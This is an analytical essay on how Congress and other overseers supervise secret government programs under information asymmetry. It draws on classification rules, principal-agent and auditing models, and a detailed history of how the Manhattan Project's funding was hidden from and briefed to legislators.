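# Overseeing Secret Programs with Limited Information

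## What is a secret program, and who is supposed to watch it?

A secret program is a government activity that officials hide, wholly or partly, from the public and most of the government. It may be a weapon in development, a spy satellite, a wiretapping operation or a covert action, meaning an operation abroad whose sponsor intends to stay hidden. It spends public money and must follow public law, so someone outside the program has to check what its managers do. This overseer may be a legislative committee, an auditor, a court or a regulator. The overseer's difficulty is information asymmetry, the gap between what the managers know about the program and what the overseer knows. Every organization has such a gap, but the managers of a secret program may lawfully widen it.

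Much of the public record on overseeing secret programs with limited information comes from the United States, where Congress has funded such programs since the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. Officials who must supervise the training of artificial intelligence models, whether in companies or in classified government projects, now face a similar lack of information.

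### Classification and special access

Classification is the first restriction on access to a secret program. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set the rules that the Pentagon's current policies apply. An authorized official may mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". To see the information, a person needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know". An executive official judges that need, which is awkward when the person is an overseer from another branch of government.

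Some secret information is kept in compartments, which are open only to people admitted by name, whatever clearance they hold. A special access program applies the same idea to a whole activity, with stricter access rules than its classification level alone would require. Under Obama's order, only the heads of a few departments, the director of national intelligence and their principal deputies may ordinarily create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules will not protect it. The War Zone's *Special Access Programs and the Pentagon's Ecosystem of Secrecy* sorts the Pentagon's programs into acquisition, intelligence, and operations and support. Many are nested, with compartments under "umbrellas" and sub-compartments under those.

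They also differ in how much the government will admit. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) gives the current definitions:

- An **acknowledged** program is one whose existence the government admits, while it keeps the details classified.
- An **unacknowledged** program is one whose very existence is secret. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that has long tracked government secrecy, gives the example of Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project that the government once refused to admit.
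- A **waived** program is an unacknowledged program that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress, after determining that such reporting would harm national security.

Under the department's policy, waived programs remain subject to congressional oversight, but by very few people. On each committee with jurisdiction, the chair, the ranking minority member, the staff directors and one security manager may have access. Anybody else needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary.

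### Why managers restrict access

In broad terms, classification is meant to reduce the chance that a person or foreign nation will obtain government information and use it to do harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Managers who want to keep out even overseers with security clearances usually cite the risk of leaks, the need to protect sources, or the need to act quickly.

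The argument from leaks is partly arithmetic. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has one chance in a thousand of disclosing it, independently of the others. If *n* people know the secret, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For a program of 50 people, that is about 4.9 percent. Adding 37 legislators, roughly the combined membership of the two congressional intelligence committees in the late 2000s, raises it to 8.3 percent. If the program already employs 2,000 people, adding the same 37 raises the chance only from 86.5 to 87.0 percent. The rate is invented, and legislators may well have stronger or weaker motives to talk than engineers do. But the comparison shows that the argument has much more force for small operations than for a large weapons program with contractors in several states.

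Exposing an intelligence source is a different worry, because the harm is hard to undo. A foreign government that learns somebody is reading its cables will change its ciphers, and one that identifies a spy will arrest him. Even a finished intelligence report can reveal its source if only a few people could have known what it contains. Obama's order normally requires officials to set a declassification date no more than 25 years ahead, but it makes an exception for information that would reveal a human source. It makes another for the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

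Speed matters too. Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the Pentagon from starting a special access program until 30 days after it has notified the defense committees. That wait is tolerable for an aircraft that takes ten years to build, but it would be unworkable for a hostage rescue. Congress has accepted this for covert action, and lets the president give notice afterwards if the matter is too urgent.

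These are good reasons, but a manager with something to hide would give them too. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. It also encourages people to challenge improper classification, but only if they are "authorized holders" of the information, who by definition already have access to it. The Information Security Oversight Office, which polices the classification system, has a right of access to special access programs, but an agency head may restrict that right to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs.

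### How Congress came to watch

Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 and left its supervision to small subcommittees of existing committees. According to the CIA's own summary, *Legislative Oversight of Intelligence*, formal hearings were rare and the agency's director dealt with the chairmen in person. No member of Congress knew of the U-2 spy plane until December 1955, a year into the program, when the director mentioned it to a senator over cocktails, according to a book review published by the CIA.

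Proposals for a dedicated committee had begun to circulate by then but made no progress for twenty years. The press changed matters in 1974, when reporters revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Congress was also discovering how little it had heard about the agency's operations in Chile and Southeast Asia. It responded that year with the Hughes–Ryan amendment, which barred spending on covert action without a finding, which then meant the president's determination that the operation was important to national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, this was the first statute to give Congress a basis for overseeing such operations.

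The Senate and the House then each set up a temporary committee to investigate, led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike. Rosenbach and Peritz's *Congressional Oversight of the Intelligence Community* summarizes what the inquiries found in 1975–76, including spying on American citizens, illegal wiretapping and cover-ups. The targets of the wiretaps included civil rights leaders. Church concluded that the agencies' immunity from oversight had been "a basic reason for the failures, inefficiencies and misdeeds of the past".

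The inquiries support only part of that causal claim. They showed that the abuses took place while oversight was weak. It is harder to say whether better-informed overseers would have stopped them, because many in Congress thought the old subcommittees were too close to the agencies to be objective, and more information would not help overseers who preferred not to know. Congress addressed both the lack of information and the lack of objectivity, with new powers and new members.

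The Senate created its permanent Select Committee on Intelligence on May 19, 1976, by 72 votes to 22. *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Kaiser, 1978) stresses that authority over both legislation and budgets was unusual for a select committee. The House created its own committee on July 14, 1977.

The duty to inform these committees came slightly later. The Congressional Research Service traces it to an order that President Jimmy Carter issued in 1978 and to the intelligence authorization act of 1980, which turned the order's terms into law, although Rosenbach and Peritz date it to the National Security Act of 1947. Since the 1980 act, the agencies have had to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned activities, and to report illegal acts and serious failures. After the Iran–Contra affair, in which officials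 secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, an act of 1991 required the president to inform Congress in writing of all the CIA's covert actions. Presidents have often told only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the four party leaders in Congress and the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees.

### The overseers and their powers

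Two kinds of committee now do most of Congress's oversight of secret programs. Authorizing committees approve programs and set their limits. These are the armed services committees for the military and the intelligence committees for the spy agencies. Appropriations committees grant the money. Both kinds can ask for budget estimates, documents, briefings and testimony, and Rosenbach and Peritz regard the committees' joint control over approval and funding as Congress's most important source of leverage. The Senate has also sometimes delayed confirming a nominee until the executive branch agreed to share more information.

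The Department of Defense specifies who in Congress may have access to special access programs. Members of the defense committees may have access to every non-waived program within their committee's jurisdiction. The intelligence committees may see only the military programs that the secretary or deputy secretary has designated as intelligence-related, so the department decides which of its programs those committees can review. Each party on a committee may have one professional staff member with access to all the non-waived programs, and legislators' personal staff may not have access to any. However, a provision that Congress added in 2021 to the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* forbids the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from reducing the defense committees' access to classified programs.

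Other overseers work by audit or by judgment:

- An **inspector general** audits and investigates from inside an agency, with access to its records and staff, and also reports to Congress. The CIA has had an independent one only since an act of 1989, which Congress passed because it doubted, after Iran–Contra, that the agency would examine itself. The president appoints the CIA's inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice.
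- The **Government Accountability Office**, Congress's audit agency, may ask for accounts and evidence of performance. Its staff can enter a special access program only for a specific project. Unless existing legislation already assigns the work, the Pentagon consults the chairs and ranking members of the defense committees before it lets them in.
- The **Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court**, which Congress created in 1978, rules on government requests to conduct national-security surveillance. Its judges may demand the facts behind a request and an account of how officials carried out earlier orders. They usually hear from the government alone, and only about the surveillance that the government brings before them.

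All of these overseers depend to some degree on the executive branch for access. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) forbids contractors to give program material to Congress without approval from the department's special access office. It also directs that office to arrange audits so that auditors see what their duties require with less need for detailed briefings. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it means that someone other than the auditor has estimated in advance what the audit will need.

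### Five things an overseer may or may not know

"Congress knew about the program" can mean almost anything. It helps to separate five kinds of knowledge, here with the U-2 as the example.

| Kind of knowledge | What the overseer of the U-2 would have known |
|---|---|
| Existence | The CIA has a secret aircraft project |
| Cost | What the aircraft and their flights cost each year |
| Purpose | The aircraft are to photograph military sites in the Soviet Union |
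| Workings | They cross Soviet territory at heights that its air defenses cannot yet reach |
| Product | The photographs show fewer Soviet bombers than the US Air Force had estimated |

Someone can know one of these things about a program without knowing most of the others. A president who reads an intelligence report knows what the program produced but may not know how it works. An appropriator may approve a program's funding inside a larger budget line without learning that the program exists. Knowing that it exists is especially important, because nobody can ask about a program they have never heard of. For the same reason, Rosenbach and Peritz argue, the power of hearings depends largely on what Congress already knows.

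Overseers have three main ways to learn more. In a budget review, they examine what a program requests and spends, which shows them its cost and sometimes gives the first hint that it exists. They can also demand that managers justify the program. This gets them the managers' account of its purpose and, if they press, of how it works and what it produces. In a restricted briefing, managers inform a few named overseers instead of the whole committee. The briefing can in principle cover all of these subjects, but the overseers who receive it may have nobody with whom to check what they heard.

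In practice, legislators get more detail about a secret program's cost than about what it does. When Congress designed an annual report on special access programs in 1987, it asked for each program's actual cost in every past year, its estimated total cost, and estimates for six individual years starting with the current one. It asked only for "a brief description" of the program and "a brief discussion" of its major milestones. A legislator with that report would have a fair chance of noticing an overrun, but the report would be much less useful for detecting illegality. Wiretapping foreign embassies and wiretapping civil rights leaders can use the same equipment, cost the same amount, and fit the same one-line statement of purpose. Only someone who knows how the program works, including whom it targets, can tell them apart.

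## What does an overseer lose by not knowing, and how much can be recovered?

Economists describe the overseer's difficulty as a principal–agent problem. A principal, here Congress, delegates work to an agent, here the managers of a program, who know more about the work and may have different aims. The problem arises when their interests diverge and Congress cannot see where. Congress would lose little by not knowing if the managers wanted exactly what it wanted, and managers with other aims could do little harm if Congress saw everything.

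An agent may have *hidden information*, which is a fact that only the agent knows, such as what a satellite really costs or whether it works. The agent may also take *hidden action*, which the principal can't see, such as working carelessly or tapping the wrong telephones. A principal who sees results but not effort can pay by results, as a publisher does with an author's royalties. This helps less with a secret program, because its overseers may not see the results either. If appropriators never read the intelligence a program produces, they can't base its funding on the quality of that intelligence.

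Most of the classic models deal with hidden information about cost, which is easier to put into an equation than misconduct.

### What a monopoly on cost information is worth

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen built the best-known model of an agency that alone knows its costs. His bureau is the only supplier of its service and wants the largest possible budget. The legislature announces the most it would pay for each quantity of the service. The bureau then picks the quantity that brings it the largest budget, provided that the budget covers the cost.

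An example with invented numbers shows how much the legislature can lose. Suppose that Congress values *Q* reconnaissance flights at 20*Q* − *Q*² million dollars, and that they cost 4*Q* + *Q*² million. Each extra flight is worth less than the last one and costs more. The best number is four, which are worth $64 million and cost $32 million. Niskanen's bureau asks for eight, which are worth $96 million and cost $96 million, so Congress pays for twice as many flights as it should and has no net gain. If flying were cheaper, say 4*Q* + *Q*²/4 million, the bureau would ask for ten flights and a budget of $100 million. It would need only $65 million to fly them and could spend the other $35 million on staff it did not need.

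Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that no sensible legislature would open a negotiation by revealing the most it would pay. In their model, a committee pays a flat price per unit, and the result depends on which side has to speak first. With the original costs, the three arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Flights | Budget | True cost | Value to Congress | Net gain to Congress |
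|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen's bureau chooses | 8 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Committee first says how many flights it would buy at each price | 5 | 50 | 45 | 75 | 25 |
| Bureau first says how many flights it would supply at each price | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 32 |

In the last row, Congress recovers the whole loss without independently learning anything. The bureau tells the truth because it does not know what price the committee has in mind. If it promised fewer flights than it could afford at some price, it would give up part of its budget, and if it promised more, it could not deliver them.

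This depends heavily on the bureau wanting a large budget. A contractor who wanted profit would overstate the cost of each flight, and Congress would buy fewer than three flights, for a gain of about 21. Miller and Moe note that an official who prefers slack money to a large budget would behave like the contractor. The committee must also hide its own wishes, which is hard when the manager remembers last year's appropriation.

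Later critics have also doubted that the bureau has more bargaining power than the politicians. Casas-Pardo and Puchades-Navarro (2001), in *A Critical Comment on Niskanen's Model*, preferred to treat the two as monopolists bargaining with each other, and found that this relationship does not in itself lead to oversupply. But secrecy shifts power back toward the bureau, because it removes the rival suppliers and published prices that a committee could use to check the price the bureau quotes.

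### What an audit has to threaten

A committee that does not trust the quotation can send an auditor. Audits take money and staff time, and in a secret program they also let more people in on the secret, so the overseer wants no more audits than necessary.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when an audit is worth its cost. In his model, one party has an uncertain income that others can see only by paying for an audit, which reveals it perfectly. Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on that income, so it has to be a fixed sum. Townsend showed that, under fairly general conditions, the best contract calls for an audit only when income is low. For example, a company pays a fixed amount on its bonds and opens its books only when it says that it cannot pay. A budget built this way would give a program a fixed sum and audit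 only its requests for more. A program that needed less than the fixed sum would keep the difference, which the overseer would give up by not auditing it.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better. If the auditor checks every claim of hardship, and a liar who is caught loses everything, lying is much worse than telling the truth. The auditor can therefore skip some claims and still get honest answers. With a harsher penalty, the auditor can check fewer claims.

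The trade-off is easy to see in a budget request. Suppose that a program costs 60 and its manager requests 100. With probability *p* an auditor examines the request, recovers the 40 of padding and imposes a penalty that the manager values at *F*. Padding then gains the manager 40 with probability 1 − *p* and costs *F* with probability *p*. It does not pay when *pF* is at least 40(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

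*p* ≥ 40/(40 + *F*).

With a penalty of 20, the auditor must examine two requests in three. With a penalty of 120, one in four is enough.

Now suppose the auditor is allowed to see the program's main accounts but not a sub-compartment that holds some of the contractors' bills. If an audit then finds the padding only half the time, the required *p* doubles, and if it finds the padding only a quarter of the time, the required *p* quadruples.

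| Penalty | Audit always finds the padding | Finds it half the time | Finds it a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2/3 | 4/3 (impossible) | 8/3 (impossible) |
| 120 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 (every request) |

A probability above 1 means that no number of audits will deter the manager. With the penalty of 20 and an auditor who misses half the padding, a manager audited every year still expects to gain 10 from each padded request.

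So a heavy penalty can make up for poor access, but overseers of secret programs have trouble imposing one. A budget cut also hurts the people who depend on the program. It is hard to publicly disgrace the manager of a program that officially does not exist, and a trial may expose the program's secrets. Heavy penalties also make mistakes more harmful. Audits in Townsend's model are never wrong, but a real auditor with half the documents may mistake a prudent reserve for padding and punish an honest manager.

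The same arithmetic applies to hidden action if the 40 stands for whatever the manager gains from a breach. An audit can both deter padding and return the money to the Treasury, but it can only deter a breach such as an illegal wiretap, because the auditor cannot undo it.

The threat to audit must also be believable. The political scientist Jeffrey Banks, in *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (1989), modeled a legislature that decides whether to audit only after seeing the agency's request. It can accept the request, reject it, or pay for an audit and set the budget at the true cost. In a variant, it can also make a counteroffer. Under either procedure, the legislature will not audit when the cost of an audit exceeds the benefit it expects.

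Auditing only when the expected savings cover the cost is reasonable in each case but harmful overall. Suppose that half of all programs cost 100 and half cost 60, that the cheaper ones can pad their requests to 100, and that an audit costs 10. If no program padded, auditing a request for 100 would waste 10, so the committee would stop auditing, and padding would then be safe. The committee will keep auditing only if at least a quarter of the requests for 100 are false, because a one-in-four chance of recovering 40 just covers the cost. That happens when a third of the cheaper programs pad. If restricted access halves the auditor's chance of finding padding, the committee needs to suspect half of the requests for 100 before an audit is worthwhile, and by then every cheaper program may be padding.

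A committee that could bind itself in advance to audit one request in four, with the penalty of 120 and full access, would deter all of them. This favors giving the work to an auditor with a fixed schedule, who does not have to justify each audit by what it is likely to find. If the audits worked as a deterrent, the auditor would find very little wrong. Zegart (2011), in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, similarly argues that the prospect of a hearing can dissuade officials from acting at all, which looks to outsiders like no oversight.

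### When silence counts as an admission

An overseer can also leave the searching to the manager and ask for proof that the program deserves its money. Two economists independently explained why this can work well. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered sellers who know how good their products are, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who chooses what to show a buyer. In both cases the buyer treats missing information as bad news, which forces the seller to disclose.

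Suppose a committee funds a warning satellite according to how reliable it thinks the satellite is. A test has put the reliability at 90, 70, 50 or 30 percent, and the committee thinks these results are equally likely. The manager can show the test report or withhold it, but cannot forge it.

1. If the committee assumed that a silent manager had an average satellite, it would put the reliability at 60 percent. A manager with a result of 90 would do better to show the report.
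2. The committee can work this out, so it knows that silence means 70, 50 or 30, which average 50. A manager with a result of 70 now shows the report too.
3. Silence now means 50 or 30, an average of 40, so a manager with a result of 50 also discloses.
4. Only the manager with a result of 30 has nothing to gain by speaking, and the committee correctly reads silence as 30.

The committee has learned the result in every case without sending in an auditor. But the argument holds only if the evidence is hard to fake, as a test report may be but a confident oral briefing is not. The committee must also know that the evidence exists and act on the manager's silence.

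Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that managers can hide bad results when the audience cannot tell whether they have any evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody has tested the satellite yet. A silent manager may then be hiding a bad result or may have no result to show. Managers with results of 50 and 30 both keep quiet, and the committee, averaging over all the possibilities, puts a silent manager's satellite at about 53 percent, well above the worst result of 30. If the chance of an untested satellite were only one in ten, the manager with a result of 50 would disclose it, and the committee would put a silent manager's satellite at about 39 percent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* similarly finds that some information always stays hidden when a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive.

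Secrecy gives managers another innocent explanation for silence, because the rules may forbid them to answer. Dye's calculation still applies, with a ban on disclosure in place of a missing test. The more often such bans are genuine, the more bad news managers can hide.

Even a committee that draws the right conclusion may be unable to act on it. If the country has no other warning satellite, legislators may still pay for this one in full even if they believe it works 30 percent of the time. The manager then loses nothing by withholding the report.

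An overseer can close some of these gaps by requiring the program to create evidence. If the law sets a date for the test and requires the program to log it, somebody can check a claim of "no results yet." Withholding part of the money until the report arrives gives the program a reason to report, but only if the overseer is willing to let it run short of funds.

### Patrols and alarms

Overseers initiate audits and demands for justification themselves, but in an open program, outsiders start much of the oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for violations, from "fire alarms", in which they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain when an agency harms them. Legislators on patrol spend time on agencies that are behaving well, while alarms alert them to problems that somebody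 already cares about and that other people have done most of the work of finding. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that seldom patrols is not necessarily neglecting its duty.

How much Congress relies on alarms is debatable. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive branch more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. An alarm is also useful only if someone responds to it, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that researchers know much less about why individual legislators choose to intervene than about the procedures that allow them to.

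Still, alarms can greatly reduce the auditing needed. In the padding example, suppose rival contractors or reporters expose half of all padding without an audit, and with the same consequences as an audit. If the penalty is 20, auditors then need to examine only one request in three instead of two in three. They don't need to examine any if the penalty is 120.

Secrecy blocks almost every step in raising an alarm. A person has to know they have been harmed, know which agency did it, and be free to say so with some evidence. A farmer who loses a subsidy is notified by letter, but the target of a secret wiretap is told nothing and, if the wiretap works, will never suspect it. A company that loses a contract for a secret aircraft may know exactly what went wrong, but its employees have signed nondisclosure agreements. A foreign government that spots a spy plane can hardly complain to a committee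 of Congress. Wasted money harms taxpayers in general, who would have little reason to organize over one program even if they could read its accounts.

Few organized groups focus on intelligence. Of the 25,189 interest groups Zegart counted in a 2008 directory, 1,101 (about 4 percent) dealt with foreign policy, and she judges that intelligence attracts even weaker support. The people best placed to sound an alarm about a secret program are usually its own employees, who take a considerable risk in doing so.

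An overseer of a secret program therefore has to patrol more, in exactly the conditions that make patrols expensive and unreliable.

### What the models leave out

Nearly all of this reasoning assumes that the overseer knows roughly what it might find. Both parties in Townsend's model know the odds of every income, and the satellite committee knows which test results are possible. That is plausible for the tenth satellite in a series, but for the first of its kind, the committee may not know whether a normal cost is 60 or 600, or which tests to ask about.

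The models also assume that the manager knows the truth. Engineers who have spent ten years on a rocket may sincerely believe that it will work next year, at half the price. A penalty for lying has no effect on them, and an auditor will find that their books match their beliefs. The overseer needs a second technical opinion, which is hard to get if everyone qualified to give one already works on the program.

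Scholars also disagree about how often managers set out to mislead. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe one group who assume that officials systematically exploit their expertise, so that delegating power amounts to giving it away, and another who assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. Researchers can look for evidence when an agency is open, but the best evidence about a secret program is often inside it.

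The most serious omission is the overseer's own motives. Every calculation above depends on the committee wanting its 40 back. But legislators may prefer not to know about an illegal program, because once they learn of it they must either object, and perhaps take the blame for the next attack, or stay quiet and share responsibility. Even in open government, committees respond to alarms partly to look good to interest groups and constituents, as MacDonald and McGrath (2016) observe, and legislators get little of that reward for secret work. Zegart argues that electoral incentives have led Congress to weaken its own oversight of intelligence. In the audit example, an overseer who would rather not know sets *p* at zero, whatever the penalty.

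## What did Congress learn by questioning the Manhattan Project's spending?

The Manhattan Project was an early test of these ideas. Appropriators questioned its budget, one demanded that the War Department justify it, and officials gave a restricted briefing to a handful of congressional leaders. The most revealing source is the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), in which Under Secretary Robert Patterson told Secretary Henry Stimson what he had disclosed to the appropriators, what he had refused to answer, and what he thought would satisfy them.

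### Money that Congress had already voted

At a meeting in October 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, to find out what an atomic bomb would cost, and indicated that he would find the money (National Constitution Center, *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, 2018). The sums were small at first. In December, Bush expected the next stage of research and pilot plants to cost four or five million dollars, according to the physicist Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

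The Army took over in 1942 and began to build factories and whole towns, still without asking Congress for new money. It drew mainly on two accounts that Congress had already funded: "Engineer Service, Army", which paid for the Army's engineers, and "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised and whose name could cover almost any factory. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, explained in his memoir that his plans changed too fast for regular budgeting, so the War Department gave him funds "as required" (quoted in Pry, 2010, *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*).

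A member of an appropriations committee who read these accounts line by line would not have learned about a bomb, or even that there was a secret to ask about. Groves intended this secrecy. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history, he applied his rule of compartmentalization to everyone, including members of Congress, and nobody was to have access simply because of his office.

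### Truman asks about land near Pasco

The Manhattan Project's land purchases were harder to hide than its spending. The Army was acquiring a large site at Hanford, near Pasco in Washington State, and had to move many people off it, some of whom went to court. In June 1943 a Senate committee investigating waste in the defense program, chaired by Senator Harry Truman, began to ask about these purchases.

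Groves had Secretary of War Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigations, to protect military security and avoid publicity. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for the project. Truman had learned where the Army was buying land and that Stimson considered the purpose too secret to discuss. He did not know that the Manhattan Project existed until he became president in April 1945, when Stimson and Groves briefed him in full.

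Truman gave up his inquiry in exchange for a senior official who would have to answer for the project if it went wrong. In terms of the auditing models, he gave up the audit and relied on the penalty. But the penalty could come only after the money was spent, and until then Truman had no way to tell whether the project was going wrong.

Truman's committee may not have lost interest at once. Patterson recalled that it had once "made up its mind" to visit the Pasco site and that the War Department had refused. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist announced that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. The Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary system of press restraint, quickly had the story withdrawn. In peacetime, such a report might have prompted complaints from displaced farmers, contractors and local officials,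 and given the senators more to ask about.

### The briefings of 1944

By early 1944 the project needed more money than its borrowed accounts could supply. Its leaders estimated they would need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945 and decided they could not get it without telling someone in Congress why they needed it. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to brief the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate.

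On February 18 Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, in his office, along with the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin. Stimson outlined the project's history, its cost so far and the amount needed to finish it. Bush explained the science and the likely power of the bomb, and Marshall described its place in Allied strategy. The legislators pledged their full support. In June, Stimson, Bush and the War Department's budget officer repeated the briefing for the Senate party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

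That makes seven, and Pry also counts "just seven in all". The figure of eight comes from the introduction to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, who investigated the appropriation. Neither the introduction nor Edmondson, who said "seven or eight", names an eighth, so seven is the better figure for the legislators whom officials told about the bomb at these two meetings. Other members also knew that a secret project existed. Patterson wrote that he and Marshall had mentioned it "in a general way" in a closed session of the House subcommittee on military appropriations, to explain why the War Department was asking for so much money.

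The leaders then helped hide the request. In Groves's account, Rayburn would learn in advance how the money would appear in the bill and tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had looked into these items with Stimson and Marshall and that nobody should question the items. According to Statecraft, Congress approved $800 million for the project in 1944, in a clause headed "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of what the bill contained.

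The seven legislators learned the project's purpose and roughly how the weapon would work, which was far more than they could have learned from a budget line. But they had little means of checking what they heard. Rayburn later said he had never heard of Bush before the meeting, and Thomas wrote that he had never come across the word "fission". One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to tell even his staff where he was going, so he could hardly have prepared technical questions.

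Bush thought this did not matter much. In a 1949 book that Pry quotes, he argued that successful politicians are good at judging whom to trust, and that Congress put billions into the bomb because its leaders trusted Stimson. This is a reasonable way to decide whether an official is honest, but it is less useful for deciding whether he is right about the physics, which Stimson, a lawyer, had himself taken on trust. The bomb worked, but the leaders would presumably have pledged the same support, on the same evidence, to a bomb that would not have worked.

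The briefings also test the argument from leaks. Rayburn told a historian that he had once noticed one of the seven looking guilty while talking to a reporter. The reporter knew the secret, and Rayburn persuaded him not to write about it. If the story is true, one legislator in seven leaked, which is much worse than the one in a thousand assumed in the earlier example. The project's own staff also leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports the number of cases in which investigators found that classified information had reached unauthorized people. Most seem to have been careless talk. But few of the workers knew what they were making, so a single leak from the legislator, who did know, could have done more damage than hundreds of theirs.

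### What Patterson told the appropriators, and what he refused to tell them

A year after the first briefing, the arrangement was under strain. On February 25, 1945, Patterson reminded Stimson that the project employed 120,000 people and had struggled to recruit them. Members of Congress had been hearing from constituents about great waste and expensive housing. Patterson wrote that the members were growing restless over the project's size and cost, and because they could learn nothing officially about its nature. The constituents' complaints were the "fire alarms" described earlier, though constituents could report only what they saw, such as roads, houses and idle workers.

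Two weeks before he wrote, Patterson had asked the House subcommittee that handled mid-year funding requests for permission to move other War Department funds into "Expediting Production," which was running short. In closed session, he said that the Manhattan District, as the Army called the project, needed more money. He said the work was most secret, directed by the president, and of the first importance to winning the war. When questioned, he disclosed that the department had spent $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions, and the members did not object to the transfer.

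The subcommittee learned the project's scale from the $1.2 billion figure, which was more than half of the $2.19 billion that Groves later reported spending by the end of 1946. The members could now ask whether any weapon was worth that much, but they could not answer because they did not know what the weapon was.

Members learned much less from the refusals. They could not read Patterson's silence as an admission, because he had an honest reason for it whether the project was going well or badly. They were also not going to cut off a war project that the president had ordered, so Patterson could refuse without consequences.

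Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, made it harder for the War Department to refuse Congress. He sat on a different subcommittee, for military appropriations, and often turned up at military sites, at his own expense, to look for waste. According to Thomas's memoir, which Edmondson cites, Engel realized something unusual was going on at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, because the War Department would not let him in. He had insisted on a visit about a year earlier, and Patterson had talked him out of it "at least for the time being". Now Engel had written to Stimson, and Patterson saw the letter and scolded Engel for dictating it to a stenographer.

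On February 24 Patterson, Groves and an aide met Engel in the office of John Taber, another Republican appropriator, with Taber's colleague Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson praised the people in charge and the companies that held the contracts. He also told the three members that he did not know the nature of the project, although Groves, who was in the room, certainly did. Either compartmentalization had left Patterson unable to answer the most important question, or his claim was false and a convenient way to end the discussion.

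Engel answered that he had a duty to ask what the department was spending public money on. He said he had "gone the limit" and would demand an investigation unless he found out more. Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson called "most friendly", suggested as a compromise that the department show Engel a rough table of costs to date, divided into land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Engel indicated that this might be enough, though he still very much wanted to see the Tennessee site.

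Patterson asked Stimson to decide by Tuesday night, because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday. Most of Engel's leverage came from that deadline. He had one vote and no seat on the subcommittee, but he could discuss the project in open session. By threatening to do so, he achieved more in a day than the subcommittee had by asking polite questions for a whole session.

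The proposed table suited the department because it addressed the rumors of waste and revealed little else. An appropriator can judge the price of a road or a house by comparing it with others. According to Pry, the government had paid $34 an acre for farmland at Oak Ridge, a price that members from farming districts could have judged. They had nothing to compare with a plant for separating uranium isotopes, because none had existed before. Such a table could reveal an extravagant housing contract but not the risk of a much larger waste. If the bomb didn't work, the whole $1.2 billion would have been wasted, even if the Army had paid reasonable prices for the roads.

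Patterson recommended showing Engel the costs of "land, housing, roads, etc.", and thought this would satisfy him for now. He also proposed that the congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives, "of outstanding discretion and reliability", to take a general look at the two main sites.

### Five congressmen at Oak Ridge

Stimson then enlisted Taber's help. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the two persuaded Engel to drop his objections on the House floor in return for a promise that he could visit some of the project's "outside installations". On April 10 Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen", as quoted in the same history.

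Roosevelt's death two days later delayed the tour, and Truman, who now knew what the project was, approved it. In May five members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at the site. They were Engel, Taber, George Mahon, Buell Snyder and the chairman, Clarence Cannon. No senators took part, and a Senate group went to Hanford only after Japan had surrendered.

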